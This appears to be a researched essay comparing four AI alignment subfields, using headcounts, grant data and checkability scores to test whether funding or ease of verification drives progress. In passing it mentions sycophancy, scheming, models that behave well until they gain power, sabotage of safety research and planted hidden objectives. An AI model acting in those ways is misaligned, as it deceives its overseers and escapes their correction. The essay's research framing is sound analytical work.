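# Alignment subfields as natural experiments in funding and checkability

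## The question, the four subfields and what a natural experiment requires

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check the systems' work. Capabilities research is the much larger effort to make the same systems more capable. Many people in the field think alignment advances more slowly, but they disagree about why. Some attribute the difference to alignment having far fewer people and far less money, and others to its results being harder to check.

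A generous count in 2023 found about 300 full-time technical safety researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning as a whole, a ratio of about 300 to 1. The larger figure was a guess, but a plausible one, since about 30,000 people had attended a single machine-learning conference in 2021. The ratio also depends on which group one counts. At OpenAI, about 7 of some 400 employees then worked on aligning systems more capable than their supervisors, or roughly 1 in 57. These numbers are now out of date. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of events, grants and papers with an essay on how the field's research directions rose and faded, counts 890 distinct safety preprints for 2023 and 3,813 for 2025. But the argument people built on the ratio does not depend on the exact figure. If a few hundred researchers have not solved alignment, that is only weak evidence that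 nobody can, because an effort of that size could not have produced GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time) either.

The rival explanation is checkability (often called "verifiability" in the literature), meaning how quickly, cheaply and reliably others can tell whether a research result is right and does what it is meant to do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that capabilities researchers can often check whether a number went up, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. Much alignment work resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. But some of it is conceptual, and with no experiment or proof to settle the matter, researchers can only think and argue, much as philosophers do. Carlsmith is worried about AI systems taking over alignment research in the future, but he bases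 this worry on how well humans have judged each kind of work in the past, so his argument also bears on past progress.

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an essay also about the prospect of automated research, argues that only the end goal of safely building an AI far more capable than people is unusually hard to verify. According to the essay, judging whether a paper is technically correct, or whether a tool works on the assumptions of its own subfield, is no harder than in other fields. Capabilities researchers can also push up the wrong number, and one of its examples is ChatGPT's sycophancy, or habit of flattering users. The essay concedes that machine learning has tighter feedback than most fields. If the essay is right, checkability explains less of the gap between alignment and capabilities than Carlsmith's account suggests, but it could still distinguish one kind of alignment research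 from another.

The disagreement matters most for what a funder should expect from more money. Someone who blames a lack of resources can point to cancer research, where 300 perfectly coordinated people would produce far fewer results than today's large and wasteful field. Someone who blames weak checks will expect much of the new money to go to work that only looks good, and may think that a large increase in public funding would leave the field worse off.

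### Four subfields with one purpose

Comparing alignment with capabilities cannot settle this question, because the two differ in funding, checkability and commercial appeal all at once. Four subfields of alignment offer a narrower comparison. They share a broad purpose and several charitable funders, but differ considerably in budget and in how easily an outsider can test what they produce.

Preference-based post-training further trains a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, using human judgements of which answers are better. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A typical result is a higher score on a measure of helpfulness or harmlessness. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that these methods have become the standard way to tune commercial language models.

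Interpretability researchers study the inside of a neural network to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Carlsmith's example is a 2025 analysis in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal circuits behind several behaviours of a language model. In one case the model worked backwards to decide what false answer to give. The researchers then intervened on the features they had found to test whether these caused the behaviour.

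Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. For example, two models might argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The subfield's boundary is loose. In 2023 Burns and colleagues tested whether weak supervision could still bring out a stronger model's abilities, and Carlsmith groups this experiment with studies of how models generalise.

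Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents, largely without reference to how people build real ones. It typically produces formal definitions and theorems. In 2016, for example, Garrabrant and colleagues tried to formalise reasoning under logical uncertainty, the situation of someone who has not yet worked out whether a mathematical statement is true.

Very roughly, post-training has large commercial budgets and quick feedback, while agent foundations has little money and few outside tests. Interpretability and scalable oversight fall somewhere in between, though their order may differ between funding and checkability. Subfields' positions also change over time. Carlsmith lists the early proposals for scalable oversight, such as AI debate in 2018, among conceptual work, and notes that researchers could test such ideas only once models had improved.

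### What Snow's water companies had that most comparisons lack

Nobody can assign budgets to research subfields at random to study the effects. Epidemiologists often face the same obstacle, and one way around it is to use a natural experiment, a situation in which a cause varies for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Researchers can then compare groups almost as if someone had assigned them at random.

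The classic natural experiment comes from London in the 1850s. The physician John Snow, best known for having the handle taken off a pump in Broad Street, suspected that water carried cholera. His stronger evidence came from south London, where two companies piped water from the Thames. In January 1852 the Lambeth Company closed its pumping station in the city and moved to Thames Ditton, three miles above the tidal part of the river, according to Michigan State University's *Impure water and the propagation of cholera in South London*. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company kept drawing water that contained the city's sewage. When cholera returned in 1853, the statistician William Farr noticed fewer deaths in the districts that Lambeth water reached. Snow strengthened the comparison in an 1854 article, excerpted by Michigan State University, where he wrote that the gap between the two sets of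 districts "did not exist in 1849", during the previous epidemic and before the move.

He then compared individual houses. In part of south London the two companies served neighbouring homes, and many residents did not know which one supplied them. Both companies supplied rich and poor, in large houses and small, and the textbook *Inferential Thinking* quotes his conclusion that there was "no difference whatever in the houses or the people receiving the supply". According to *The role of natural experiments in hepatology research*, cholera was ten times as common in homes with the downstream water; other accounts give different ratios, but all show a very large gap. Coleman, in *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow’s 1854 South London ‘Grand Experiment’*, reanalysed the south London data with present-day methods and found that they support Snow. One of those methods is difference-in-differences,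 which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in a group that was not. Snow's comparison of 1849 with 1853 already had that form.

Snow's comparison was informative because the cause varied sharply once one company had moved its intake, a household's own risk of cholera did not determine which company supplied its water, and the other differences between the two groups were small, as Snow took care to establish. *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* (de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2021) states that whatever assigns people to one group or the other must not be a consequence of the outcome, and must be independent of the outcome's other causes. If the first condition fails, there is reverse causation, where the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. If the second fails, the comparison is distorted by a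 confounder, a third factor that affects both cause and outcome.

Few natural experiments are as clean as Snow's. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, define them more broadly, as any event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different exposure. They treat near-random assignment as one end of a spectrum. They still require a specific event or process, and de Vocht and colleagues warn against applying the term to ordinary comparisons that lack one.

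By that requirement, the four subfields are a poor natural experiment. Their budgets came from funders' choices rather than a single event, and funders may have favored subfields that were already getting results, which would be reverse causation. Post-training is also confounded because it makes chatbots easier to sell, and a company that wants a better product will both spend more and try harder. A ranking of the four is therefore an ordinary observational comparison with some useful features. Sudden changes in funding come closer to Snow's case. For example, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety groups lost grants from its charitable fund for reasons unrelated to their research.

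### What each explanation predicts

Despite these weaknesses the two explanations lead to different expectations, and the differences are sharp enough to look for.

| Subfield | If resources set the pace | If checkability sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-based post-training | Fast progress across the board, in line with commercial budgets | Fast progress on qualities that raters can judge, slow progress on those they cannot |
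| Interpretability | Dependable results accumulate faster as budgets grow | Papers multiply with money, but disputes last until researchers agree on tests |
| Scalable oversight | Modest progress that slows when a major backer leaves | Progress comes when experiments with known answers become possible |
| Agent foundations | Slow progress that would quicken with funding | Proofs accumulate, with little agreement on their relevance, whatever the budget |

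Post-training is near the top of both columns and agent foundations is near the bottom of both, so this ordering, the easiest to observe, cannot distinguish between the explanations. The middle rows and changes within a subfield over time are more useful for that.

The resource explanation would be weakened if a subfield's funding grew several times over while its settled results did not, or if a poorly funded subfield made more progress than a richer one of similar age and difficulty. The checkability explanation would be weakened if agent foundations produced results that outsiders came to accept and use while it still lacked outside tests. It could also be weakened if interpretability's findings became dependable as budgets rose but its tests stayed as disputed as before.

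Post-training provides a further test in which funding is roughly constant. Developers train models against a measurable proxy, such as how often raters prefer an answer, in order to reach a target, such as a model that stays honest when nobody can check it. If funding matters most, a well-funded subfield should make progress on both. If checkability matters more, the proxy should improve a great deal and the target much less.

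Funding and checkability may not be rival explanations. Carlsmith treats poor evaluation and inadequate resources as separate ways for automated alignment research to fail, either of which could be enough. Money might then buy progress only where results can be checked, so an extra million dollars would do a lot for post-training and little for agent foundations. A single ranking of the subfields could not distinguish this from an effect of checkability alone. To tell them apart, we would need to see budgets change in subfields that differ in checkability.

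Funding and checkability may also both matter little. Progress could depend on the difficulty of each problem, the presence of a few unusually good researchers, or the arrival of more capable models to study. If better models drive progress, subfields that depend on experiments should advance together whenever models improve, whatever their budgets. This explanation is hard to separate from checkability, because better models also make some ideas testable for the first time, as happened with scalable oversight. Chance could also make the ranking by progress resemble the ranking by funding, so a near match would be weak evidence that funding matters. Four subfields can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking by progress would match the ranking by funding exactly one time in 24, and would be at most one swap of neighbours away one time in six.

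No published study that runs this comparison in full has turned up, so it has to be assembled from separate arguments about checkability and separate data on funding and results. *A genealogy of AI safety* comes closest. It compares grants with paper counts for each research direction, but doesn't grade how checkable the directions are. Interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as its roughly $1 million in itemised grants would predict at the field's average rate, while scalable oversight and agent foundations have fewer than their grants would predict. On its face, this counts against the resource explanation. But the grant figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own researchers, which is a serious omission for interpretability. The comparison also excludes reward modelling, the category that covers RLHF, because it has no itemised grants. Paper counts measure attention,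 which can rise without progress, and the dataset's author describes its causal interpretations as open to dispute.

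## Estimating the money and people in each subfield

Grant data don't cover researchers employed by companies, so an estimate of each subfield's funding has to start with headcounts and convert them to money. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), one person's full working time. Two people who each spend half their working week on a problem count as one FTE.

### Counting people

The most complete survey of the field is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). It sorts about 800 papers, posts and other links into research agendas and gives a rough FTE range for most of them. The compilers warn that they specialize in almost none of these agendas and spent only about two hours on each. They also used only public information.

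Shallow Review estimates that more than 500 FTEs work on post-training "in some sense". The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), estimated 1,000+. Half the workforce is unlikely to have left in a year, since Shallow Review's *Methodology* puts the whole field's growth at around 20% a year. The number is vague because the same training run makes a model more useful, more obedient and safer, and nobody can say which part of an engineer's week went on alignment. The difference between the two estimates therefore has more to do with what counts as alignment work than with how many engineers there are.

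Interpretability has the opposite problem of too many numbers. Arb Research splits it into 14 agendas. The largest, with 100–200 FTEs, is reverse engineering, which tries to recover the algorithm a network has learned. Three more have upper estimates of 100: sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features (50–100), monitoring concepts inside a model (50–100), and activation engineering, which alters internal activity to steer the output (20–100). The other ten are smaller, and the smallest has 4 people.

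Adding all 14 gives 384–934 FTEs, but that sum is too high because many people appear under several agendas, which is allowed according to the *Methodology* page. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, is listed under five. Two agendas, "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", have the same ten names and the same range of 30–60. The ten include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom does this full time. If the average researcher appears twice, which is a guess, the true range is about 190–470.

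Another way to count is by organisation. A list from September 2025 covers 70 technical safety groups with a total of 645 FTEs and gives each group a single label. The ten groups labelled interpretability have 122 FTEs, including 40 at Anthropic, 29 at the start-up Goodfire and 15 at the non-profit Transluce.

Giving each organisation a single label includes people who may not work on interpretability and leaves out some who do. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although Arb Research names 13 safety teams there and only one is called Interpretability. Another, Scalable Alignment, belongs to a different subfield. Without Anthropic the total falls to 82. Transluce could also be classified elsewhere, since Arb Research places its agenda, AI systems that explain other AI systems, next to debate and other oversight methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team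 is counted in a miscellaneous category with the company's other safety staff, and most academics outside self-described safety groups are not counted. A range of 120–470 FTEs for interpretability runs from the organisation list's total to half the agenda total.

The two methods agree fairly well for small groups but not for the large companies. The organisation list has 10 people at Redwood Research and 8 at Timaeus, which studies how structure forms in a network during training; the 2024 edition had 9 and "10+?". For OpenAI, the list has 15 people, while the 2024 edition gives 80 for the safety systems group, with the caveat that many of them worked on preventing offensive language and copyright violations. The list also evidently leaves out nearly all post-training engineers, since there are more than 500 of them and they would make up most of its total of 645 people.

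Scalable oversight is harder to count than either. The organisation list puts it in the miscellaneous category, with jailbreaks and adversarial robustness. Arb Research gives 2–20 FTEs for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, down from 10–50 a year earlier. It gives 1–10 for the supervision of AI systems that improve other AI systems, and 5–10 for asymptotic guarantees, a theoretical programme closely tied to debate. Those three add up to 8–40, but there are no figures for debate itself or for the oversight teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Three comparable agendas in the 2024 edition added up to 21–110, including OpenAI's project to build an automated alignment researcher, whose team no longer exists. Taking the lowest and highest of these totals gives a range of 8–110 FTEs.

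Agent foundations is small on any count. The organisation list has three active groups with a total of 8 FTEs, plus 10 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose entry ends in 2024, when it moved into policy. Arb Research names eight people for the core agenda but gives no total. Four neighbouring theoretical agendas add 6–33 people, again with overlap. For example, Abram Demski, the only person named for research on agents that modify themselves, is also among the eight. I estimate roughly 8–40 people, with the upper end combining the eight names and the 33.

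The agenda counts may be too low for the subfields whose results are hardest to check. Arb Research tries to include early and ill-defined work but admits that it mostly captures problems on which people can already write a paper, and those are more likely to have checkable answers. A researcher who has spent a year thinking about what an agent is, and has published nothing, is easy to miss. Such omissions would make people seem to follow checkability more closely than they do.

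### Turning headcounts into budgets

Most alignment money pays for staff and what they use, so multiplying a subfield's headcount by a cost per person gives an estimate of its budget. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grants and company spending last updated in January 2025, suggests that an employee costs an organisation about twice their gross salary. That figure is a compromise between two tax returns, in which total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times at Redwood Research.

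By that method, one employee costs about $300,000 a year at Conjecture, a small alignment company, $400,000 at DeepMind and $600,000 at OpenAI or Anthropic. The *Overview* multiplies these costs by the number of people on each company's safety team (5–20 at OpenAI, 10–40 at Anthropic) and gets a total of $32 million a year for the four companies, with a range of $19–54 million. The salaries date from when Anthropic had 164 employees, so current costs are probably higher.

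If each FTE costs $300,000 to $600,000 a year, annual staff costs are $150–600 million for post-training, $36–282 million for interpretability, and $2–66 million for scalable oversight. Each range is the product of two rough guesses, so little beyond its order of magnitude can be trusted.

The method does not suit agent foundations. At the lower rate, the subfield's 8–40 people would cost $2.4–12 million a year. But the 2024 edition lists only $123,000 in public grants over two years for a three-person project on the mathematical theory of agents. That is about $20,000 per person per year, so these researchers either had other income or worked for very little. Much of this work needs no laboratory, and some of the researchers are independent.

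### Grants, public money and venture capital

Philanthropy is the best documented source of money, though funders rarely report it by subfield. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025). According to the *Overview*, it spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund spent about $4.3 million, and its median grant was $25,000, compared with $257,000 for Coefficient Giving.

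The totals are now much larger. Manifund (2026), a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, has a table of funders that lists Coefficient Giving at $409 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. SFF goes from $35 million to $64 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, now renamed, gave $1.2 million in 2025 and expects to give $4 million in 2026. The table adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting because funders also give to one another.

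The 2026 figures are forecasts, and some are crude. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), an earlier version of the same table, estimated one funder's giving for the year by taking the increase up to June in a total on that funder's website and doubling it. It put SFF's giving at $20–40 million, well below the later figure of $64 million.

These totals cover governance, advocacy and training as well as technical research, and much of the technical share goes outside the four subfields. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its grantmakers recently recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research. Redwood is best known for AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers. Other large grants fund work in more than one subfield. FAR.AI announced over $30 million in 2025 commitments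 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). FAR.AI's stated aim is robustness, but it also publishes a good deal of interpretability research. The most detailed breakdown of SFF's 2025 round, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), has no category narrower than "AI", which received about $34 million, or 86%.

Two second-hand figures partly get round this problem. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, an automated fact-checking site, cites an analysis of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants that found $28 million for technical safety, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. If that is right, about $9 million was left for everything else, including interpretability, oversight and theory. The same site reports that the funder's 2025 call for technical proposals offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, or less than $2 million per area on average.

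The other way to estimate funding is to add up grants project by project. The 2024 edition lists publicly announced funding for 2023–4 by agenda. The interpretability entries with dollar figures total about $4.6 million over the two years, and the agent foundations entries total about $240,000. Post-training and scalable oversight have no figures because companies pay for nearly all of that work internally.

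A single grant makes up more than half of the $4.6 million interpretability total. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $2.6 million to EleutherAI, an open research group, for interpretability. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds only about $1 million for the entire subfield, so its dataset must have missed this grant, filed it elsewhere or measured grants differently. Using $4.6 million instead would reduce the 37-fold excess of papers over grants to about eightfold, if nothing else changes. That is still large, but such ratios depend heavily on how a few grants are classified.

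Governments provide less money, and it is even harder to divide among subfields. The US National Science Foundation committed $20 million to AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI, but the taskforce's remit included international coordination and regulation. Britain is still an important backer of individual agendas. Its AI Security Institute funds the 5–10 people working on asymptotic guarantees and, together with the research agency ARIA, supports the mathematical theory of agents. Agent foundations therefore has some public funding, though much less than the announced totals might suggest.

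Venture capital matters mainly for interpretability, through firms such as Goodfire. A start-up's fundraising total is a poor measure of its research budget, because the money lasts several years and also pays for products and sales. In the extreme case, the 2024 edition lists $4 billion for Anthropic with the note "safety fraction unknown". Headcount is a better guide. At $300,000–600,000 each, Goodfire's 29 people would cost $9–17 million a year, two to four times the two-year total of itemised interpretability grants.

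### Raters and computing power

Post-training also involves paying people to compare a model's answers, a cost that headcounts and grant lists leave out. Developers usually buy these judgements from outside contractors. If a developer bought a million comparisons at $5 each, it would spend $5 million, the cost of 8 to 17 employees at the rates above.

The real figure could be estimated from the revenue of data-labelling firms or from the published budgets of open models. The first estimate would be too high, because the firms also sell data for other purposes. The second would be too low for the industry as a whole, because the largest developers train more models and keep their spending private. Any estimate will also go out of date as developers replace human judgements with machine-generated ones. Arb Research counts 50–150 FTEs working on synthetic data for alignment, against 20–50 on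 the quality of human data. A fall in spending on raters could therefore mean that feedback has become cheaper rather than that developers have lost interest.

Estimates should count computing power separately from money, partly because money cannot always buy it in a useful form. A well-funded university group can rent processors, but it cannot study the inside of a commercial model whose developer keeps the weights secret. Company accounts are also little help. DeepMind reported spending £1.3 billion in 2024, but Arb Research notes that this leaves out most of what Google spends, including the computing behind its Gemini models. A post-training run also improves both the product and the model's safety, so any division of its cost between them is arbitrary.

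Subfields also differ in how much computing they need. Redwood, which runs experiments on language models, had a much higher ratio of expenses to wages than MIRI, which was then mainly a theory group, and computing probably explains some of the difference. Post-training and interpretability need a lot of computing. Scalable oversight needs it for experiments but much less for theory, and agent foundations needs almost none. Doubling the budget would therefore pay mostly for people in some subfields and mostly for computing in others.

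With all this included, post-training clearly has the most money and agent foundations almost certainly the least. Interpretability has more people than scalable oversight, since even its lowest estimate is slightly above scalable oversight's highest. In the table, "fair" means that two separate counts roughly agree, "weak" means that the figure depends on one team's guesses or on an assumed cost per person, and "poor" means that the figure leaves out large parts of the subfield.

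| Subfield | People (FTEs, 2024–5) | Staff cost per year | Itemised public grants, 2023–4 | Largest omission | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based post-training | 500–1,000 or more | $150–600 million | None listed | Human raters and computing | People weak, money weak |
| Interpretability | 120–470 | $36–282 million | About $4.6 million | Computing; some company and academic staff | People fair, money weak |
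| Scalable oversight | 8–110 | $2–66 million | None listed | Debate researchers and company teams | People poor, money poor |
| Agent foundations | 8–40 | $0.1–12 million | About $0.24 million | Independent and unpublished researchers | People fair, money poor |

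## Judging how easily results can be checked

Checkability is harder to estimate than funding because it combines several properties that need not go together. Four questions separate them. The first is how much time and money a check takes. The second is whether judges who work independently reach the same verdict. The third is how close the check comes to measuring the target, since a quick, inexpensive and undisputed check can still measure only a proxy. The fourth is whether anyone can run the check safely, since some tests are informative only if someone takes the risk that the result is wrong.

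### What the published schemes cover

Carlsmith bases his contrast between capabilities and alignment work on three kinds of research, distinguished by how people evaluate them. In "number go up" research, a precise metric determines success. This includes some alignment work, such as raising a model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. "Normal science" covers experimental work and mathematics, which has strong methods of checking. In conceptual research, people have to judge the work before any experiment or proof can settle it.

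Carlsmith's division depends on the available tests rather than on the kind of thinking involved. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Forecasting does count, because people have to act on a forecast before they can find out whether it was right.

Carlsmith bases this ranking mostly on expert agreement, which is more common in the sciences than in philosophy or politics. He allows for a partial exception, since philosophers often agree about which papers are good while disagreeing about which conclusions are true. The ranking is less useful for judging whether a check measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a model's honesty score can rise quickly and indisputably without the model becoming more honest when nobody is testing it.

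*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, focuses on that gap. It uses the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task has none, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. For example, people easily recognise a picture of a bus, though it is hard to specify what makes it one. Others are troublesome because human judgement on them is systematically flawed, and "fuzzy task" below means only these.

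Two fuzzy tasks matter most in the argument. The first is judging what proxies imply, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, because researchers can't observe directly whether a very capable model would misbehave in a dangerous situation. The second is combining many results into one verdict. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a model is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, a reader who treats them as independent will be overconfident, and the conclusion could be wrong even if every paper is correct. Checkability therefore depends partly on the whole body of work, which is a problem for any comparison that counts papers.

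In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin (2026) explains why researchers settle for proxies. The most direct way to test a method is to use it, but that can be dangerous. Giving a new drug to patients is more informative than testing it in a petri dish, but the drug may kill them. Capabilities research often has safer options in between. A developer who wants an AI that makes money could train it on a virtual trading account, then a real one, and then the value of a whole company. Each step is more direct and riskier, but even at the last one an irresponsible company might learn something from several attempts.

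Alignment may not have such intermediate steps. Nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training. The safe alternative is to ask people whether the research looks good, but Griffin doubts that optimising for this is wise. Whether better tests exist depends partly on how well lessons from present models carry over to much more capable ones. People who expect AI systems to change gradually have more reason to trust today's experiments.

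Jason Wei, an AI researcher writing about capabilities, argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task easy to check: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. The list covers speed, agreement and closeness to the target, but not safety, perhaps because the benchmarks Wei has in mind rarely cause harm.

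Wei also points out that people can make a task more checkable by doing work in advance. Reading a stranger's code is tedious, but someone who has written a good set of tests can check any number of solutions quickly. This complicates the comparison with funding. Writing tests and answer keys costs money, so a well-funded subfield may be easier to check partly because it can pay for them.

### A forecast that scored ten research areas

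A more detailed set of scores comes from a forecast of whether AI will speed up safety or capabilities research first. The forecaster rated ten research areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings meaning that AI should help sooner, and took a weighted average. Four of the areas are close to the subfields compared here.

| Factor, worded so that a high rating favours automation | Weight | Post-training | Interpretability | Scalable oversight | Alignment theory |
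|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.00 | 7.62 | 4.00 | 2.12 |
| Routine engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 6.75 | 4.56 | 5.00 | 1.50 |
| Plenty of papers and code to train on | 0.2 | 7.00 | 4.88 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 7.38 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 1.38 |
| Limited by labour rather than computing | 2.5 | 4.38 | 7.88 | 6.75 | 10.00 |
| Low risk that AI systems sabotage the work | 0.4 | 7.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
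| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 9.38 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 1.88 |
| Weighted average | | 6.21 | 5.53 | 4.76 | 4.04 |

The other safety areas were AI control (5.78) and tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93). The other capabilities areas were improvements to initial training (5.37), data generation (6.22), training efficiency (7.09) and the software that lets models act as agents (7.35). The five safety areas averaged 5.21 and the five capabilities areas 6.45. Post-training is a capabilities area here, so its ratings cover work that makes models more useful in general, including work with no alignment purpose.

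The weighted averages are a poor measure of checkability because they mix it with other factors. Alignment theory gets a 10 for needing almost no computing power, and that one rating accounts for more than 70% of its weighted points. Clear feedback is the factor closest to checkability, and on it the safety areas average 3.43 and the capabilities areas 7.50, a much wider gap than in the weighted averages. Interpretability and scalable oversight have the same rating, so the forecast does not help rank the two middle subfields.

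The two decimal places imply more precision than the method supports. The forecaster spent about a week skimming samples of papers and AI-written reports, then averaged their own ratings with those of three chatbots, giving their own more weight. The feedback factor also combines cost, agreement and closeness to the target in one number, and no factor covers whether a decisive test would be safe. One critic argued that the lead of capabilities research will shrink because, once models can do week-long tasks, testing them on such tasks will be slow and developers will need quicker proxies of their own.

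### One typical claim from each subfield

Each subfield produces many kinds of result, so it is easier to score one typical claim from each:

- Post-training: people prefer the new model's answers to the old model's.
- Interpretability: a particular group of internal features causes a particular behaviour.
- Scalable oversight: judges choose the right answer more often after two models have debated it.
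- Agent foundations: a certain way of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements provably avoids certain errors.

The scores below run from 1 (hard to check) to 5 (easy to check). The cost and agreement scores apply to the check that researchers normally run. The target score reflects how much that check reveals about the property they ultimately want. The safety score reflects whether anyone could safely run a more direct test. All are rough judgements, and each subfield's experimental record could change them.

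| Claim from | Cost | Agreement | Target | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Interpretability | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 |
| Scalable oversight | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Agent foundations | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.75 |

Post-training results are the easiest to check, since a rater can compare two answers in minutes. Raters differ over individual answers, but a large sample usually shows which model they prefer. However, they reward answers that look good to them, which may not be honest or correct. Developers get a more direct test when they release a model, and can then correct faults such as sycophancy. Release is much less informative, and much more dangerous, if a model behaves well only until it has enough power to stop.

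Researchers usually check the interpretability claim by intervening on the features, which takes computing power, skilled staff and access to the model's internals. They may then agree that the output changed but not that the proposed explanation is right or covers everything important. The claim gets a higher target score than post-training because the experiment tests what happens inside the model rather than how its answers look, though only on the inputs the researchers tried. For a more direct test, they can give a model a hidden objective and see whether their tools find it. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment of this kind by Marks and colleagues. It is safe, but a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

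The scalable oversight claim is easy to agree on because researchers test it on questions whose answers they know but withhold from the judge. Preparing the questions and recruiting judges takes some time. But the goal is to supervise AI on questions that nobody can answer unaided, and success on easier ones may not carry over. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if AI systems debated it for them. A more direct test would use the method to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors, but they might not notice if the method failed.

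A few specialists can check the agent foundations theorem in days or weeks for little money, and they will almost always agree on whether the proof is correct. But a correct proof is very little evidence that real AI systems resemble the theorem's idealised reasoner. The only direct test would be to build a very capable AI on the theory's principles and see whether it is safe.

### A correct proof and a useful one

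Post-training ranks first on average, but the averages don't distinguish the other three claims, even though those claims have little in common. Averaging also assumes that strengths make up for weaknesses, but a fast and undisputed check doesn't compensate for a poor proxy. It may make things worse, because researchers can improve the wrong thing more quickly.

The scores are more informative when split into two pairs of criteria. On cost and agreement combined, post-training and agent foundations both score 9 out of 10, although post-training is the best funded of the four subfields and agent foundations the worst funded. On target and safety combined, interpretability scores 6, post-training 5, scalable oversight 4 and agent foundations 2. A change of one point could put post-training level with interpretability, but agent foundations would stay last.

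Carlsmith's own examples show why the two halves need separating. He counts mathematics as normal science, yet his list of conceptual alignment research includes the 2016 work by Garrabrant and colleagues on logical uncertainty, which is full of proofs. The classification makes sense because a referee can check whether a theorem follows from its definitions, but doing so doesn't help with the fuzzy task of judging whether those definitions capture anything that matters for building safe AI.

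The forecast's feedback rating of 1.38 for alignment theory is reasonable for judging whether results are relevant but far too low for checking proofs. Someone who relied on it would expect the subfield to produce hardly any dependable results. The subfield may instead produce many dependable theorems whose value remains in dispute, so its apparent progress will depend heavily on whether an observer counts all proven theorems or only those widely agreed to be valuable.

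Post-training has a similar gap between what can be checked quickly and what developers are aiming for, but developers learn more once people use their models. Theorists may wait years for comparable evidence, and some theorems may never be tested.

### Whether ordinary science has the same problem

One objection is that scientists in every field rely on proxies and judgements of relevance, yet science still advances. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no evidence for it. They abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues give this example themselves and accept that repeated testing has often corrected such mistakes. If alignment is no worse off than physics was, its low scores are typical of research in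 general and cannot explain slow progress.

Carlsmith accepts part of this. He credits the success of the sciences to experiments and formal proof, and notes that progress is harder in fields with less of either. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Empirical alignment researchers are better placed than both groups, because they can inspect and alter every part of a model and run experiments at computer speed. They also often need less computing power than capabilities researchers do. By this argument, interpretability should be easier to check than the study of real brains.

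But Carlsmith is reassured only about the empirical part of alignment research, because the record of physics or biology is little evidence about conceptual work. He also points out that mistakes in alignment may be more serious. A capabilities team can start again after a failed training run, but if people accept a flawed argument that a dangerous model is safe, there might not be time for a second attempt.

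Bowkis and colleagues are less confident even about experiments. They agree that repeated testing works well in physics but think it works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, developers who trust an overly optimistic assessment could deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. The objection from ordinary science is therefore strongest for claims about present models, whose failures people can observe and survive.

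*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* challenges the premise that other fields manage well. It argues that checking is hard almost everywhere, and that this accounts for most of the inefficiency in the world's markets. If so, poor checkability would not be unique to alignment, but it could still slow alignment down.

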